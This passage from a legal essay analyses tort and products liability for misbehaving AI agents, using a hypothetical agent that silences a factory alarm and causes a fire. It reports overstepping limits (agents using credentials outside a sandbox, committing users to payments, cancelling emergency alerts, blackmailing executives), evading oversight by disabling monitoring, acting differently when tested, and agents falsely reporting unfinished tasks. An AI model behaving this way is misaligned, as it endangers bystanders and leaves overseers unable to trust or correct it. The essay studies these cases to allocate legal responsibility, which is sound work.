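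An outsider can rarely run this experiment because it requires the model's weights, the developer's training tasks and a lot of computing power. Under the Restatement, a plaintiff doesn't have to build a prototype if a qualified expert can explain why the alternative was practical, but federal judges often exclude experts who haven't tested their ideas. An expert could test the method on a smaller public model, but the developer would argue, perhaps correctly, that the result might not carry over to its own model.

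A defect in the agent's permissions is much easier to prove than a defect in its reward. Anyone with access to the product can switch off the agent's control of the alarms and measure what it still gets done. The plaintiff also has to show only that the developer knew the agent could change safety settings, not that it should have predicted this particular trick. A sensible plaintiff's lawyer will therefore base the claim on permissions rather than the reward, which gives developers one more reason to restrict their agents instead of retraining them.

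Confirmation steps have the same practical advantage. Yao describes an agent whose user asked it to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. A rule that the agent must ask before committing its user to a large payment would have been easy to add and would have left it free to send emails all night. (The user would still have trouble with a products liability claim, because he lost only money.)

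### Published test results

Developers increasingly publish measurements of how their models behave, and some of these could fill the gap. In November 2026, Help Net Security reported on Anthropic's tests of models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain them. Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, while its successor, Claude Mythos 5.2, did so in 3.1%.

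If Mythos 5 had taken a password it was not supposed to use and wrecked a company's machinery, the company could cite the figures as proof that a much lower rate of misbehavior is technically possible. The improvement also doesn't seem to have made the model useless, since Mythos 5.2 was better than its predecessor at finding software bugs. The figures might even help the company prove causation, which a plaintiff has to show is more likely than not. If the rates held outside the test, and Mythos 5.2 misbehaved only where Mythos 5 would have too, the newer model would have avoided about 92% of Mythos 5's incidents (35.9 of every 39).

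Anthropic would have good replies. The two models presumably differ in many ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the change that reduced the misbehaviour or show what it cost. It also doesn't show that Anthropic could have made the change when it released Mythos 5. Claude Opus 5.5, whose system card appeared in September, scored 3.3%, which moves the evidence of a safer design back by about two months, but perhaps not far enough. And Mythos 5.2 said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, so some of the improvement may not carry over to real work.

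The figures are therefore good evidence that a safer design is possible, but poor evidence that a particular alternative was available at a particular time. A plaintiff could best use them to persuade a judge to order the developer to hand over its internal comparisons, which may well isolate the effect of one change. Detailed results can also show that the company knew about a risk, so Ramakrishnan's worry that liability discourages testing applies here.

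### Improvements made after the injury

A plaintiff faces a further obstacle when the safer model appears after the accident. Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence bars a plaintiff from using a later safety measure to prove negligence or a defect in a product's design. The rule is meant to keep companies from delaying repairs for fear that a jury will treat them as an admission of fault. A plaintiff can use the measure to prove that a precaution was feasible, but only if the defendant disputes that. A developer can therefore often keep its improved model out of the trial by admitting that it could have built the model earlier and arguing only that it didn't have to.

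The rule has gaps. It covers only measures taken after the plaintiff's injury, so if a developer releases a safer agent in November and the old one starts a fire in December, the jury can hear about the safer one. Many federal courts also hold that it doesn't cover tests and investigations done after an accident, only the repairs that follow. And most allow evidence of improvements made by someone other than the defendant, so a plaintiff could use one lab's published success against a rival that hadn't adopted the same method. This partly offsets the public goods problem in alignment research, because it gives labs a reason to copy a discovery but doesn't pay the lab that made it.

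California is more generous to plaintiffs. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), the state's Supreme Court held that its version of the rule doesn't apply to strict liability. The court reasoned that a mass producer was unlikely to refuse to improve a product, and risk many more lawsuits, just to keep evidence out of one. This is one reason to plead a design defect under both strict liability and negligence, as Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) does in San Francisco. If the judge accepts that ChatGPT is a product, the jury could consider later improvements when deciding the strict liability claim, but not the negligence claim.

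The European directive lets victims cite later versions of a product as evidence, but a product isn't defective merely because a better one exists.

### Bad training data as bad manufacturing

Herbosch's argument, which turns on what counts as the "product", would spare many plaintiffs from having to find an alternative design. On a broad view, the product includes the training process, so a flaw in the training is a flaw in the design. On a narrow view, the product is only the finished set of learned numbers and the operations that turn inputs into outputs. Training data is then more like a raw material, and bad data, like bad steel, would be a manufacturing defect, for which the maker is liable however careful it was. Herbosch thinks the right view may depend on the circumstances, such as whether the developer or the deployer did most of the training, and acknowledges that no established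 case law supports the narrow view.

A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design, even if every unit has the same flaw. A bad batch of steel can ruin every bolt a factory makes in a week, and those bolts still have manufacturing defects. Similarly, a flaw shared by every copy of a model could be a manufacturing defect if, for example, the developer meant to train its agent on accurate maintenance records but a supplier sent records with the dates scrambled.

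It works badly for the factory fire because nothing in the training data was wrong. The scoring system rewarded uptime, as the developer intended, and the agent learned to silence alarms. Herbosch would extend the idea to "inadequate training", but a court can't decide whether training was adequate without some standard of how much a developer should do. That brings back the question of reasonable care that the change was supposed to avoid.

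Some developers publish documents describing how their models should behave, and a plaintiff could try to use these as the standard. If a developer has written that its agent must not disable safety equipment, an agent that does so has departed from its intended design in a fairly literal sense. Applied consistently, this argument would make developers strictly liable for almost all misaligned behaviour, since misalignment is a departure from what the developer intended. Courts would probably hesitate to go that far. Developers could also avoid this liability by publishing vaguer documents, which would leave everyone else worse off.

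### Procedures and bystanders

Ramakrishnan objects that products liability focuses juries on the wrong things. California's jury instruction on design defects directs jurors to the finished product and its alternatives, whereas the negligence instruction directs them to what a reasonably careful person would have done. Much of an AI developer's care or carelessness lies outside the model itself, in how long it tests the model, whom it gives access and how closely its staff watch for problems.

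Suppose software flags suspicious uses of a model and employees review the flags. How many reviewers the company needs depends on how good the software is, so a jury should consider the two together. But a design claim separates them, because staffing is not a feature of the product. Another problem arises if the flagging software is itself an AI model that the developer never sells. Whether the plaintiff has a products claim might then depend on how the company connected its systems, which has nothing to do with how careful it was.

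Catherine Sharkey, probably the most prominent defender of products liability for AI, replies that a plaintiff can cite choices about data and testing in a products claim too. Ramakrishnan agrees but thinks the products framework will sometimes distort the importance of those choices. Pleading both products liability and negligence doesn't fully solve this, because the jury hears the claims together and losing one can defeat the other. In *Lambert v. General Motors* (1998), a California appeals court reasoned that if the design of a Chevrolet Blazer was not defective, the company could not have been negligent in designing it.

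The other part of the objection concerns bystanders. A developer that trains a model to refuse dangerous biology questions protects the public but makes the model somewhat less useful to legitimate researchers. Ramakrishnan expects that developers already favour their paying users, and worries that law built to protect consumers will encourage them.

Neither point weakens the neighbour's case much. The agent's access to the alarms is plainly a design choice, and a properly instructed jury would count damage to the building next door among the risks. The worry about bystanders is strongest in states that rely on consumer expectations, and the one about procedures is strongest for failures like the one at OpenAI, which had monitors that could have caught its agents but didn't run them. It would be hard to call that a design defect even if OpenAI had sold the model.

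### The AI LEAD Act

Congress could settle some of this. In September 2025 Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would classify AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue over the harm they cause. Its design rule stays close to existing law. Developers would be liable for failing to take reasonable care in designing a system, and courts would again focus on reasonable alternative designs.

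The bill would therefore settle whether software is a product, at least for federal claims, but the neighbour would still have to prove that a safer agent was practical. The bill would help plaintiffs most where judges refuse to treat software as a product. It would add less in a state that already treats it as one, and a Californian plaintiff would usually prefer the state's own test, which puts the burden of proof on the developer.

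The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee and had not become law by early December 2026. If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January, someone other than Durbin, who is retiring, will have to reintroduce it. At a hearing on 30 September, Hawley promoted a forthcoming bill to make technology companies liable for attacks by AI agents, a position that puts him at odds with much of his party and the White House, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

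Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, reported that Senate negotiators were discussing another proposal, a bill that would make companies responsible for designing safe AI products. A House Democrat has proposed a draft that would make it easier for injured people to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

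## Failure to warn: what a developer must say about its agent

The neighbour has another products claim, for a warning defect, which doesn't depend on whether anyone could have built a safer agent. Section 2(c) of the third Restatement defines a warning defect in the same way as a design defect, except that reasonable instructions or warnings take the place of a safer design. Here, the developer could have sold the same agent with a notice that it sometimes silences alarms.

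Adding a sentence of warning costs almost nothing compared with a redesign, which may cost millions, so omitting one tends to look careless after an accident. Open Casebook's *Products Liability*, a set of law school materials, gives this as the reason warning cases are so contentious. A notice seems worth adding if it would have prevented even a modest number of injuries. The main drawback is that each notice takes attention away from the others, and too many cause confusion and alert fatigue.

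### What the warning would have to say

The developer's sales documents already said that the agent makes mistakes, but that probably isn't enough. Sellers generally have no duty to warn of obvious or widely known dangers, because a warning adds little for people who already know. The developer will therefore argue that everyone knows AI agents make mistakes. The neighbour will describe the danger more narrowly, as an agent switching off a temperature alarm because the alarm keeps stopping the line. The narrow description is fairer here, because a factory manager may well expect an agent to order the wrong part without expecting it to switch off an alarm.

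In an adequate warning, the developer would name the behaviour, say when it is likely and explain what to do about it. The developer might write, "This agent may silence safety alarms without asking, especially alarms that often interrupt production. Block its access to alarm settings, or install a shut-off that it cannot control."

The developer could write this warning only if it knew, or should have known, what the agent tended to do. In April 2026, a federal judge refused to pause the murder-suicide case against OpenAI. The Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports the judge's explanation that a failure-to-warn claim depends on the specific risks the company knew about, which may differ between users who harm themselves and users who harm others. A developer that had seen its agent cheat on coding tests could likewise argue that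 the cheating had taught it nothing about alarms.

### Whom the developer had to warn

The factory is the obvious party to warn because it controls the agent's permissions. The developer might reply that the factory employs experts who don't need a warning. Many courts excuse sellers from warning people whose trade already teaches them about a hazard, including electricians, plumbers and mechanics. A maintenance engineer knows what can happen to an overheating machine with no alarm but doesn't know what the agent learned in training, where the developer is the expert. The defence would be stronger if the buyer were a software company that had tested the model itself.

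The burnt worker could not change the agent's permissions, but a warning might still have helped. A worker who knows that the machine may be hot even when the alarm is silent can check the temperature gauge. Under the Restatement's commentary, whether a seller may rely on an employer to pass on a warning depends on how serious the danger is, how likely the employer is to do so, and whether the seller could practically reach the workers itself. The developer doesn't know who works at the factory, so it could reasonably send the factory a notice to post beside the machine.

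A warning protects people by letting them make a better choice, so it can't protect someone who has no choice to make. Herbosch contrasts a driver who chooses an autonomous car with a hospital patient who doesn't know that the hospital is using AI. Like the patient, the neighbour has no choice to make, and no one would expect the developer to warn them.

The neighbour can still sue over the developer's failure to warn the factory. Florida, like California, extends strict products liability to foreseeable bystanders, as the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida notes in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). But the neighbour's claim depends on what the factory would have done with the warning.

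### Would the factory have listened?

A plaintiff normally has to prove that an adequate warning would have prevented the injury. This is hard because the plaintiff must show how someone would have reacted to a warning they never saw. Many courts therefore assume that people would have followed an adequate warning unless the seller proves otherwise, which is called the heeding presumption.

The presumption grew out of a comment in the second Restatement, which allowed a seller that gives a warning to assume people will read and heed it. Courts reasoned that plaintiffs deserve the same assumption when the seller gave no warning. ALFA International (2022), a network of law firms that mostly defend companies, objects that the presumption "all but eliminates" the plaintiff's burden of proving causation, and notes that the third Restatement dropped the language about presumptions. In *Inadequate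 Product Warnings and Causation*, Geistfeld criticised a draft of the third Restatement for omitting that language. Most courts at the time presumed causation, and Geistfeld argued that without the presumption sellers would have too little incentive to warn about risks they can't remove.

Geistfeld's argument applies well to AI agents, since developers can't yet train all misbehaviour out of them. If the neighbour had to prove what the factory manager would have done if warned, the developer could often omit the warning and still win.

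The developer can still try to rebut the presumption by showing that the manager had ignored similar notices, or that the agent saved the factory $10,000 a year by adjusting alarms and the manager would have accepted the risk. The manager has a strong reason to testify otherwise, because admitting indifference about fires could prompt the neighbour to sue the factory.

### A system card that the factory never opened

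A system card is a report that a developer publishes with a new model, describing the model's abilities, the tests the developer ran and the misbehaviour it found. Suppose the maintenance agent's card is 200 pages long, and on page 140 the developer reports that in 4% of simulated jobs the agent disabled a monitoring tool that was interrupting its work. The factory bought the agent through a salesperson and never opened the card.

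The card is unlikely to count as an adequate warning to this buyer. A factory manager who reads about a "monitoring tool" in a simulation might not think of a temperature alarm, and the passage doesn't say what to do. The developer could also have put the information in a much better place, such as a two-line notice on the screen where the manager grants access to the alarms, and asked for confirmation.

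But the factory's failure to read the card could also hurt the neighbour's case. The judge in *Garcia* explained that under Florida law, plaintiffs can't blame an injury on what a product's label said if they didn't read it or already knew the danger. The developer would argue that a clearer warning on page 140 would have made no difference to a buyer who never read that far. The neighbour's best answer is that the warning's location was the defect, since the factory didn't see the warning because the developer buried it. Some courts accept this kind of argument, and it suits system cards particularly well.

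The same card might be adequate for a company that builds its own products on the model and employs engineers to evaluate it. Such a company can be expected to look for the card and to understand what a 4% rate in a simulation implies.

Developers may find published test results more useful as evidence of care than as warnings. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, a suit by the parents of a teenager who died by suicide, OpenAI cited its public safety scorecard in its answer to show that GPT-4o had passed thorough testing, as Ramakrishnan recounts. A card that reports misbehaviour is riskier to rely on, because a developer that knew enough to publish the 4% figure also knew enough to add a sentence about it to the permissions screen.

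### Dangers discovered after the sale

Some of an agent's behaviours appear only once thousands of customers are using it. Section 10 of the third Restatement requires a seller to give a warning after the sale if a reasonable seller would do so. Wilson Elser's *Revisiting the Post-Sale Duty to Warn* (2016) reports that many states now recognise such a duty and summarises the Restatement's conditions. The duty arises when the seller knows of a substantial risk (the Restatement adds "or reasonably should know"), can identify users who are probably unaware of it and can reach them effectively, and when the risk justifies the burden of warning.

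Courts have hesitated over the duty to warn after a sale mainly because tracing buyers is expensive. In *Great N. Ins. Co. v. Honeywell Int'l, Inc* (2018), an insurer that had paid for damage from a house fire blamed a ventilator's motor and alleged, among other things, a failure to warn consumers of the danger after the sale. A company that makes motors for other companies' ventilators may not know whose houses they end up in.

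An AI developer usually has a list of its customers and can message them the same day. Suppose that six months after the sale, logs from another factory show the agent silencing an alarm, without causing a fire. The developer could warn all 10,000 factories for almost nothing. If it keeps such logs but doesn't look at them, the words "should know" may still cover it. This duty to warn after the sale applies even if nobody could have predicted the behaviour at the time, so it may be the part of warning law best suited to emergent misbehaviour.

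Under section 11, though, a seller generally has no duty to recall a product unless the government orders a recall or the seller starts one voluntarily and carries it out carelessly. A developer that has already fixed the agent could therefore meet its duty to warn by emailing customers about the old version, even though installing the fix would be just as easy. The neighbour could argue that a developer that charges by the month supplies the agent again each month, and so must keep the agent's design reasonable.

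### Warnings in the chatbot suits

Plaintiffs suing over chatbots have routinely included warning claims, but judges have mostly ruled on these claims at an early stage, when they assume that the plaintiff's allegations are true. In *Garcia*, the defendants argued that the complaint didn't show that Megan Garcia monitored her son's use of technology, used parental controls or normally read software warnings. The judge knew of no authority requiring a plaintiff to plead a history of heeding warnings, and found it sufficient that Garcia alleged she would have kept her son off the app if she had known its dangers.

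She would have had good evidence at trial. According to the complaint, his parents had confiscated his phone and taken him to a therapist, who blamed social media without knowing about the app. But the case settled before the court reached the merits, as Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* notes, and the court in *Raine* had not yet decided duty, defect or causation either.

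Other plaintiffs plead failure to warn in two separate counts, one under strict liability and one under negligence, which protects them if a court decides that ChatGPT isn't a product. *Carrier v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026) and *Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026) are examples. California has grouped several of the suits as the San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), so one judge's view of these claims could affect many families.

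An allegation in one of those cases, *Shamblin*, would apply directly to agents. According to McGuireWoods (2025), a law firm, the parents claim that ChatGPT falsely told their son it was handing the conversation to a human. A maintenance agent that silences an alarm and then reports that all the machines are normal would be giving similar false reassurance. Even a good warning at the time of sale might not overcome daily reports that everything is fine.

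OpenAI's defence in the Florida State University shooting cases applies less well to the factory case. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports the company's argument that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn that could have prevented the attack. Warning a user who intends to kill people is pointless, but the factory manager didn't want a fire and would probably have welcomed a warning.

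The state suits of October 2026 deal more directly with agents, although they mainly challenge statements OpenAI made rather than warnings it omitted. Eight attorneys general accuse the company of making unfounded claims that its products were safe. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the complaints also warn of "rogue" agents that commit computer crimes or act against their users' intentions, and cite OpenAI's admissions about the Hugging Face attack. Iowa's complaint includes a separate count over the testing of autonomous agents. A developer that advertises its agent as trustworthy will find it harder to argue that a cautious paragraph in a system card was an adequate warning.

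### Why a warning doesn't excuse the design

If an adequate warning defeated every claim, the neighbour could lose against the developer because the factory ignored a warning the neighbour never saw. The commentary to the third Restatement avoids this by requiring a seller to design a danger out of a product when it reasonably can, instead of giving a warning that leaves a significant part of the danger in place. The preamble to the European directive similarly says that listing every conceivable side effect does not avoid liability.

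The difference greatly affects how much the developer spends. In the invented figures used earlier, the agent causes an average of $1,000 in fire damage per factory per year. Suppose a prominent warning costs $2 per factory per year and leads three in ten factories to block the agent's access to the alarms, which prevents $950 of damage at each of them. Average damage falls by $285, to $715. Changing the agent's reward would prevent $700 of damage at every factory, but it would cost $100.

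If the warning were a complete defence, the developer would spend the $2, owe nothing for the remaining fires and leave the agent as it was. Because victims can still bring a design claim, a developer that only warns expects to pay $715 multiplied by the victims' chance of winning. The developer will change the reward if that chance is above about one in seven, assuming a court would accept the altered design.

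A plaintiff may struggle to reach even one in seven on a claim about training, because such a claim requires experiments. A warning claim is much easier to prove. The neighbour needs the developer's test records and the documents the developer gave the factory, and jurors can compare the two without learning how reinforcement learning works. Lawyers will tend to bring the claims they can prove, and developers will tend to respond with longer documents and more confirmation boxes. The factories that follow the advice then bear the $200 annual cost of restricting the agent.

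That isn't always a bad result. A factory with old machines and a wooden roof should probably block the agent's access, while one that gets half the agent's value from letting it adjust alarms might do better to install an independent shut-off. The manager knows which kind of factory it is, but the developer doesn't. When the right precaution varies this much between customers, a warning can work better than a single design for all of them.

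Having to disclose a danger can also lead a developer to fix it. A developer that must tell every buyer that its agent silences alarms will lose sales to a rival whose agent doesn't, and it may then decide that retraining is worth $100 per factory after all. This works only if buyers read the warning, rivals are equally candid and buyers care about the danger. Few factory managers would buy an agent that might burn down their factory, but some might tolerate one that occasionally broke into a stranger's server.

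## Is emergent misbehaviour foreseeable?

A developer can warn people only about dangers it knows or ought to know about. Most of the neighbour's other claims have a similar limit, so the developer's broadest defence is that nobody could have predicted that a maintenance agent would silence an alarm. Whether this defence succeeds depends on how specific the prediction had to be and on what developers knew when this one sold the agent.

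### Where foreseeability comes in

Foreseeability can affect the neighbour's case at four points. In states that don't follow the third Restatement on this, the judge may consider it when deciding whether the developer owed a duty. The jury considers it when deciding breach and scope of liability. The design and warning claims cover only risks that were foreseeable when the developer sold the agent.

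For breach, foreseeability is a matter of degree. In the invented figures used earlier, blocking the agent's access to the alarms costs $200 per factory per year and prevents 95% of the fire damage. If a typical fire does $1 million of damage, blocking access is worth the cost when the yearly chance of a fire is above about 1 in 4,750. A developer that reasonably put the chance at 1 in 50,000 wasn't careless in leaving access open, even if the true figure was 1 in 1,000.

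A developer that never simulated a nuisance alarm can't rely on its ignorance to get a low estimate. *Operational Agency* (2026) cites the rule that a seller is "charged with knowledge of what reasonable testing would reveal", and notes that courts routinely use manufacturers' internal risk assessments to establish which hazards the manufacturers knew about. But the neighbour still has to show what a reasonable simulation would have found.

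### The kind of harm and the way it happens

The most famous American case on foreseeability is *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928). In 1924, two railway guards in New York helped a man onto a moving train and knocked loose his package, which was wrapped in newspaper. It contained fireworks, which exploded, and a set of scales further down the platform fell on Helen Palsgraf. The state's highest court ruled against her by four votes to three. Judge Cardozo reasoned that the guards might have been careless towards the man and his package, but that nothing about a small parcel suggested any danger to a woman standing that far away.

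Whether a harm counts as foreseeable can depend on the evidence presented, as two appeals over a fire in Sydney Harbour show. In 1951 a ship called the *Wagon Mound* spilled furnace oil, which drifted to a wharf where welders were working and caught fire. The wharf's owner sued, but in 1961 the Privy Council in London, then Australia's final court of appeal, held that the ship's operator owed nothing for the fire because it could have foreseen that the oil would foul the wharf but not that it would burn on water. The owners of two other ships sued over the same fire and won in 1966, because their evidence showed that a competent ship's engineer would have recognised a small but real risk of fire, and letting the oil escape had no benefit that could justify even a small risk.

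Courts usually require that a defendant could have foreseen the kind of harm, but not the exact way it came about. In *Hughes v. Lord Advocate* (1963), workers in Edinburgh left paraffin lamps around an open manhole, and a boy knocked one in. The vapour exploded and burned him badly. The House of Lords ruled for the boy because it was foreseeable that a child might burn himself on a lamp, even though the explosion was not.

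The third Restatement's test for scope of liability, the risk standard, gives similar results because it limits liability to harms from the risks that made the conduct wrongful. In the Restatement's example, a hunter hands a loaded shotgun to a child, who drops it and breaks her toe. He was careless because she might have shot someone, so he isn't liable for the broken toe.

These rules don't specify how generally to describe the harm. If the judges in the first Sydney case had asked whether "damage to the wharf from spilled oil" was foreseeable, the wharf's owner would probably have won. The Restatement's commentary concedes that no rule can determine the right level of detail.

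### Three descriptions of one fire

| What the developer had to foresee | Could it have done so? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The agent might do something harmful that nobody asked for. | Yes | The neighbour wins this point, as would almost anyone whom an agent ever injured. |
| An agent rewarded for uptime might disable a safety device that kept stopping the line, and a machine might catch fire. | Probably, if the developer sold the agent in 2026 | The neighbour probably wins this point. |
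| The agent would silence this alarm on the night when this machine was overheating, and the fire would spread next door. | No | The developer wins. |

A court is unlikely to accept the most detailed description, because hardly any accident is foreseeable in that much detail. Yao discusses a proposal at the other extreme, to treat alignment failures as foreseeable as a class even when particular ones aren't. Yao accepts that this helps to establish a duty of care, but objects that it doesn't settle how to divide fault between the developer and the user. It also gives the developer little idea of what to do differently, other than to be careful.

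The middle description fits the risk standard best, because that standard ties the risk to what the developer did wrong. If the mistake was to leave the alarm settings open to the agent, the obvious danger was that the agent would turn off an alarm and a machine would burn. The fire would be unrelated to a different mistake, such as letting the agent order parts without a spending limit. The neighbour's lawyer therefore partly chooses the level of detail by choosing which precaution to say the developer failed to take, which is another reason to base the claim on permissions.

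*Palsgraf* shouldn't be much of an obstacle to the neighbour's claim, because fires spread and the people next door are the most foreseeable victims of a factory fire.

### What developers already know

Courts judge foreseeability as of the time when the developer acted, so misbehaviour can become foreseeable as research accumulates. Developers have known since at least 2016, when OpenAI described the boat-racing agent, that a system trained to maximise a score may sacrifice whatever the score leaves out. That knowledge alone does much to establish foreseeability under the middle description.

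Some effects of training were much harder to foresee. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered coding requests with insecure code, without mentioning the security holes. They then asked the model eight open-ended questions unrelated to code. About 20% of its answers were misaligned, including statements that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers. On a broader set of questions that the team had fixed in advance, the retrained model's rate was about 6%. The effect almost disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class, so the insecure code alone can't explain it.

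Before publishing, the team asked AI safety researchers to rate how surprising various possible results would be, and the researchers rated the actual results highly surprising. A developer whose agent went wrong in this way in 2024 could fairly have said that nobody had foreseen it, but that excuse has been much weaker since early 2025.

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) reported behaviour closer to the factory fire. The company tested 16 models from several developers as agents with access to email at fictional companies. In one scenario, the emails revealed that an executive planned to shut the agent down that afternoon and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each tried to blackmail the executive in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. In another scenario, the executive was trapped in a server room with lethal heat and too little oxygen, and the agent could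 cancel the automatic alert to the emergency services. Most of the models cancelled it in at least some runs.

The scenarios were contrived, and Anthropic had deliberately left the agents few alternatives. Ramakrishnan calls such tests "toy experiments" and notes that researchers dispute what they mean. The tests are still good evidence that a reasonable developer should have considered the possibility of such misbehaviour. But they provide very little evidence of how likely it is in a real factory, which the jury also needs to know when it decides whether the developer breached its duty of care.

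*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) provides more realistic evidence. Its agents had email accounts, file storage and the ability to run commands, and 20 researchers spent two weeks trying to make them fail. The paper reports 11 case studies. One agent had no tool for deleting an email that it was supposed to keep secret, so it disabled its email program. Several agents reported finishing tasks that they had not finished. The researchers were looking for failures, so the study doesn't measure how often they occur either.

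The most useful evidence for the neighbour may be what developers themselves have disclosed. In a May 2026 report quoted by Ramakrishnan, METR wrote that companies answering a questionnaire about their own models had seen them get around constraints, falsify checks and take reckless measures to complete difficult tasks. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, writes that OpenAI reported in October that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. After that report, a developer would struggle to argue that an agent silencing an alarm was unforeseeable.

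An agent's misbehaviour can be foreseeable even when its individual actions are unpredictable. Nobody can predict which driver will crash tomorrow, but car crashes are still foreseeable. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Fluid Agency in AI Systems*, describe agents' behaviour as partly random and constantly adapting, and argue that it undermines legal doctrines that depend on tracing harm back to a person. That may be a serious problem when a court has to divide responsibility between a user and a developer, but it has less bearing on whether the developer could foresee that kind of harm. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026), which deals with invented legal citations, argues that once engineers understand the mechanism behind a failure, it looks more like a foreseeable engineering risk than an accident.

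The same fire can be foreseeable to the developer but not to the factory manager. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) notes that an agent may make hundreds of decisions after a single instruction and that users can't always foresee them, though this should change as the dangers become common knowledge. The developer, by contrast, has the test records and has watched earlier versions of the agent fail.

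### Behaviour that nobody knows how to prevent

It is much easier to predict that agents will sometimes misbehave than to prevent it. Rudaw reported that the United Nations' scientific panel on AI found "no scientific guarantees" that agents will not violate instructions. A developer could therefore admit that the misbehaviour was foreseeable but argue that no reasonable precaution would have prevented it.

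Weil expects this argument to succeed and, in the July 2026 manuscript that Ramakrishnan disputes, treats it as a reason to prefer strict liability.

Ramakrishnan's reply that releasing the agent can itself be careless works only if courts are willing to review the decision to release it. *The case for AI liability* (Weil, 2025) doubts that they are. When an SUV runs over a pedestrian, courts ask whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the danger or whether a lighter car would have been enough. Weil expects their inquiry to be equally narrow in AI cases.

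Weil describes an agent whose user tells it to start a profitable internet business. The agent sends phishing emails, steals people's identities and covers its tracks, so even a careful user would neither prevent nor notice the crime. To hold the developer liable, the victims would have to identify a specific precaution that it failed to take, and there may not be one. A Rhode Island bill that Weil helped design would remove this requirement. The developer would be liable for conduct that would be a tort if a human did it, even if the developer could not have foreseen it. This would apply only if neither the user nor any company that had modified the model intended the conduct or could reasonably have foreseen it.

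Ramakrishnan answers that courts ignore the value of a car trip because society accepts ordinary driving, including scenic detours. Society does not similarly accept the release of an AI system that carries a significant risk of dangerous behaviour. The jury also would not hear about economists' distinction between care and activity. A developer that told jurors it could not make its model less dangerous but released it anyway would risk punitive damages.

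Ramakrishnan cites the English case *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), in which a cricket ball flew out of a ground and hit a woman on the road. Lord Reid said that if cricket can't be played on a ground without creating a substantial risk, it "should not be played there at all". But the club won, because only about six balls had reached the road in 30 years. The case therefore supports Ramakrishnan only where the developer knew, or should have known, that a substantial risk remained. The Restatement's commentary, which Ramakrishnan also quotes, allows judges to rule that there is no duty when the plaintiff objects to the defendant making the product at all.

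Ramakrishnan also reports finding no case in which an AI developer defended itself by claiming that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. Defendants have instead said that they took reasonable precautions. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because most suits so far concern chatbots talking to vulnerable people, where a developer can hardly claim that no precautions were available. A developer would be more tempted to argue unpredictability after an accident with an agent that had passed every test.

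Ramakrishnan argues that when a model malfunctions egregiously, the developer either skipped a precaution that would have detected a serious risk or released the model despite knowing about it. But even careful tests can make a model look safer than it is. In Anthropic's blackmail experiment, Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in about 55% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those in which it stated that it was being tested. A developer could run a sensible test, see the lower figure and honestly underestimate the danger. Now that this problem is public, though, a careful developer would allow for it when deciding how much access to give an agent.

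Ramakrishnan seems right about most of today's agents, partly because a precaution doesn't have to be an alignment technique. In Weil's phishing example, the developer could have limited how many emails the agent sent to strangers, or had a separate system check them. In the factory fire example, the neighbour can point to the agent's permissions. Weil's gap arises when such measures also fail, or when they would make the agent useless and the remaining risk is too small for a jury to find the release negligent. These cases could become more common as agents get better at evading restrictions. Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* recommends strict liability for them, since a serious risk may remain even when everyone takes reasonable care.

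### "Entirely foreseeable"

The California Attorney General bases the "entirely foreseeable" allegation on OpenAI's decision to test models it knew were dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI had been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade and ignored or missed the earlier signs of an escape.

According to Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, the complaint attributes the figure of more than 80 losses of control to OpenAI officials, so the company would find it hard to dispute. But only losses of control before the attack can show what OpenAI should have expected in July, though later ones are useful evidence that the attack was not a freak event.

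OpenAI has described the incident in two ways that are hard to reconcile. Boone reports that the company called it an "unprecedented cyber incident" in July, and that in November its spokesperson said the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. If every major lab has identified the challenge, a reasonable developer would have anticipated it. "Unprecedented" is a fair description of hundreds of agents coordinating through a message board, but courts don't usually require harm to be foreseeable in that much detail. A Lawfare commentary pointed out that OpenAI's original disclosure described neither negligence nor a misconfigured sandbox.

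The test environment is evidence that OpenAI foresaw the risk. The company tried to keep its agents off the internet, presumably because it thought that agents practising hacking might hack someone. This precaution helps OpenAI argue that it took care, but makes it hard to argue that it was unaware of the danger.

The spokesperson's answer helps OpenAI more on breach, where the company could argue that it was no worse than its rivals. This isn't a complete defence because, as *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) notes, American courts measure negligence against reasonable practice, not merely common practice. The classic example is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), in which two tugs lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Few tugs carried reliable sets at the time, but the court held the owner responsible.

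### Blaming the agent

A careless defendant can sometimes escape liability because someone else's unexpected act came between the carelessness and the injury. Lawyers call this a superseding cause. The developer in the factory example might argue that the agent's decision to silence the alarm was a superseding cause.

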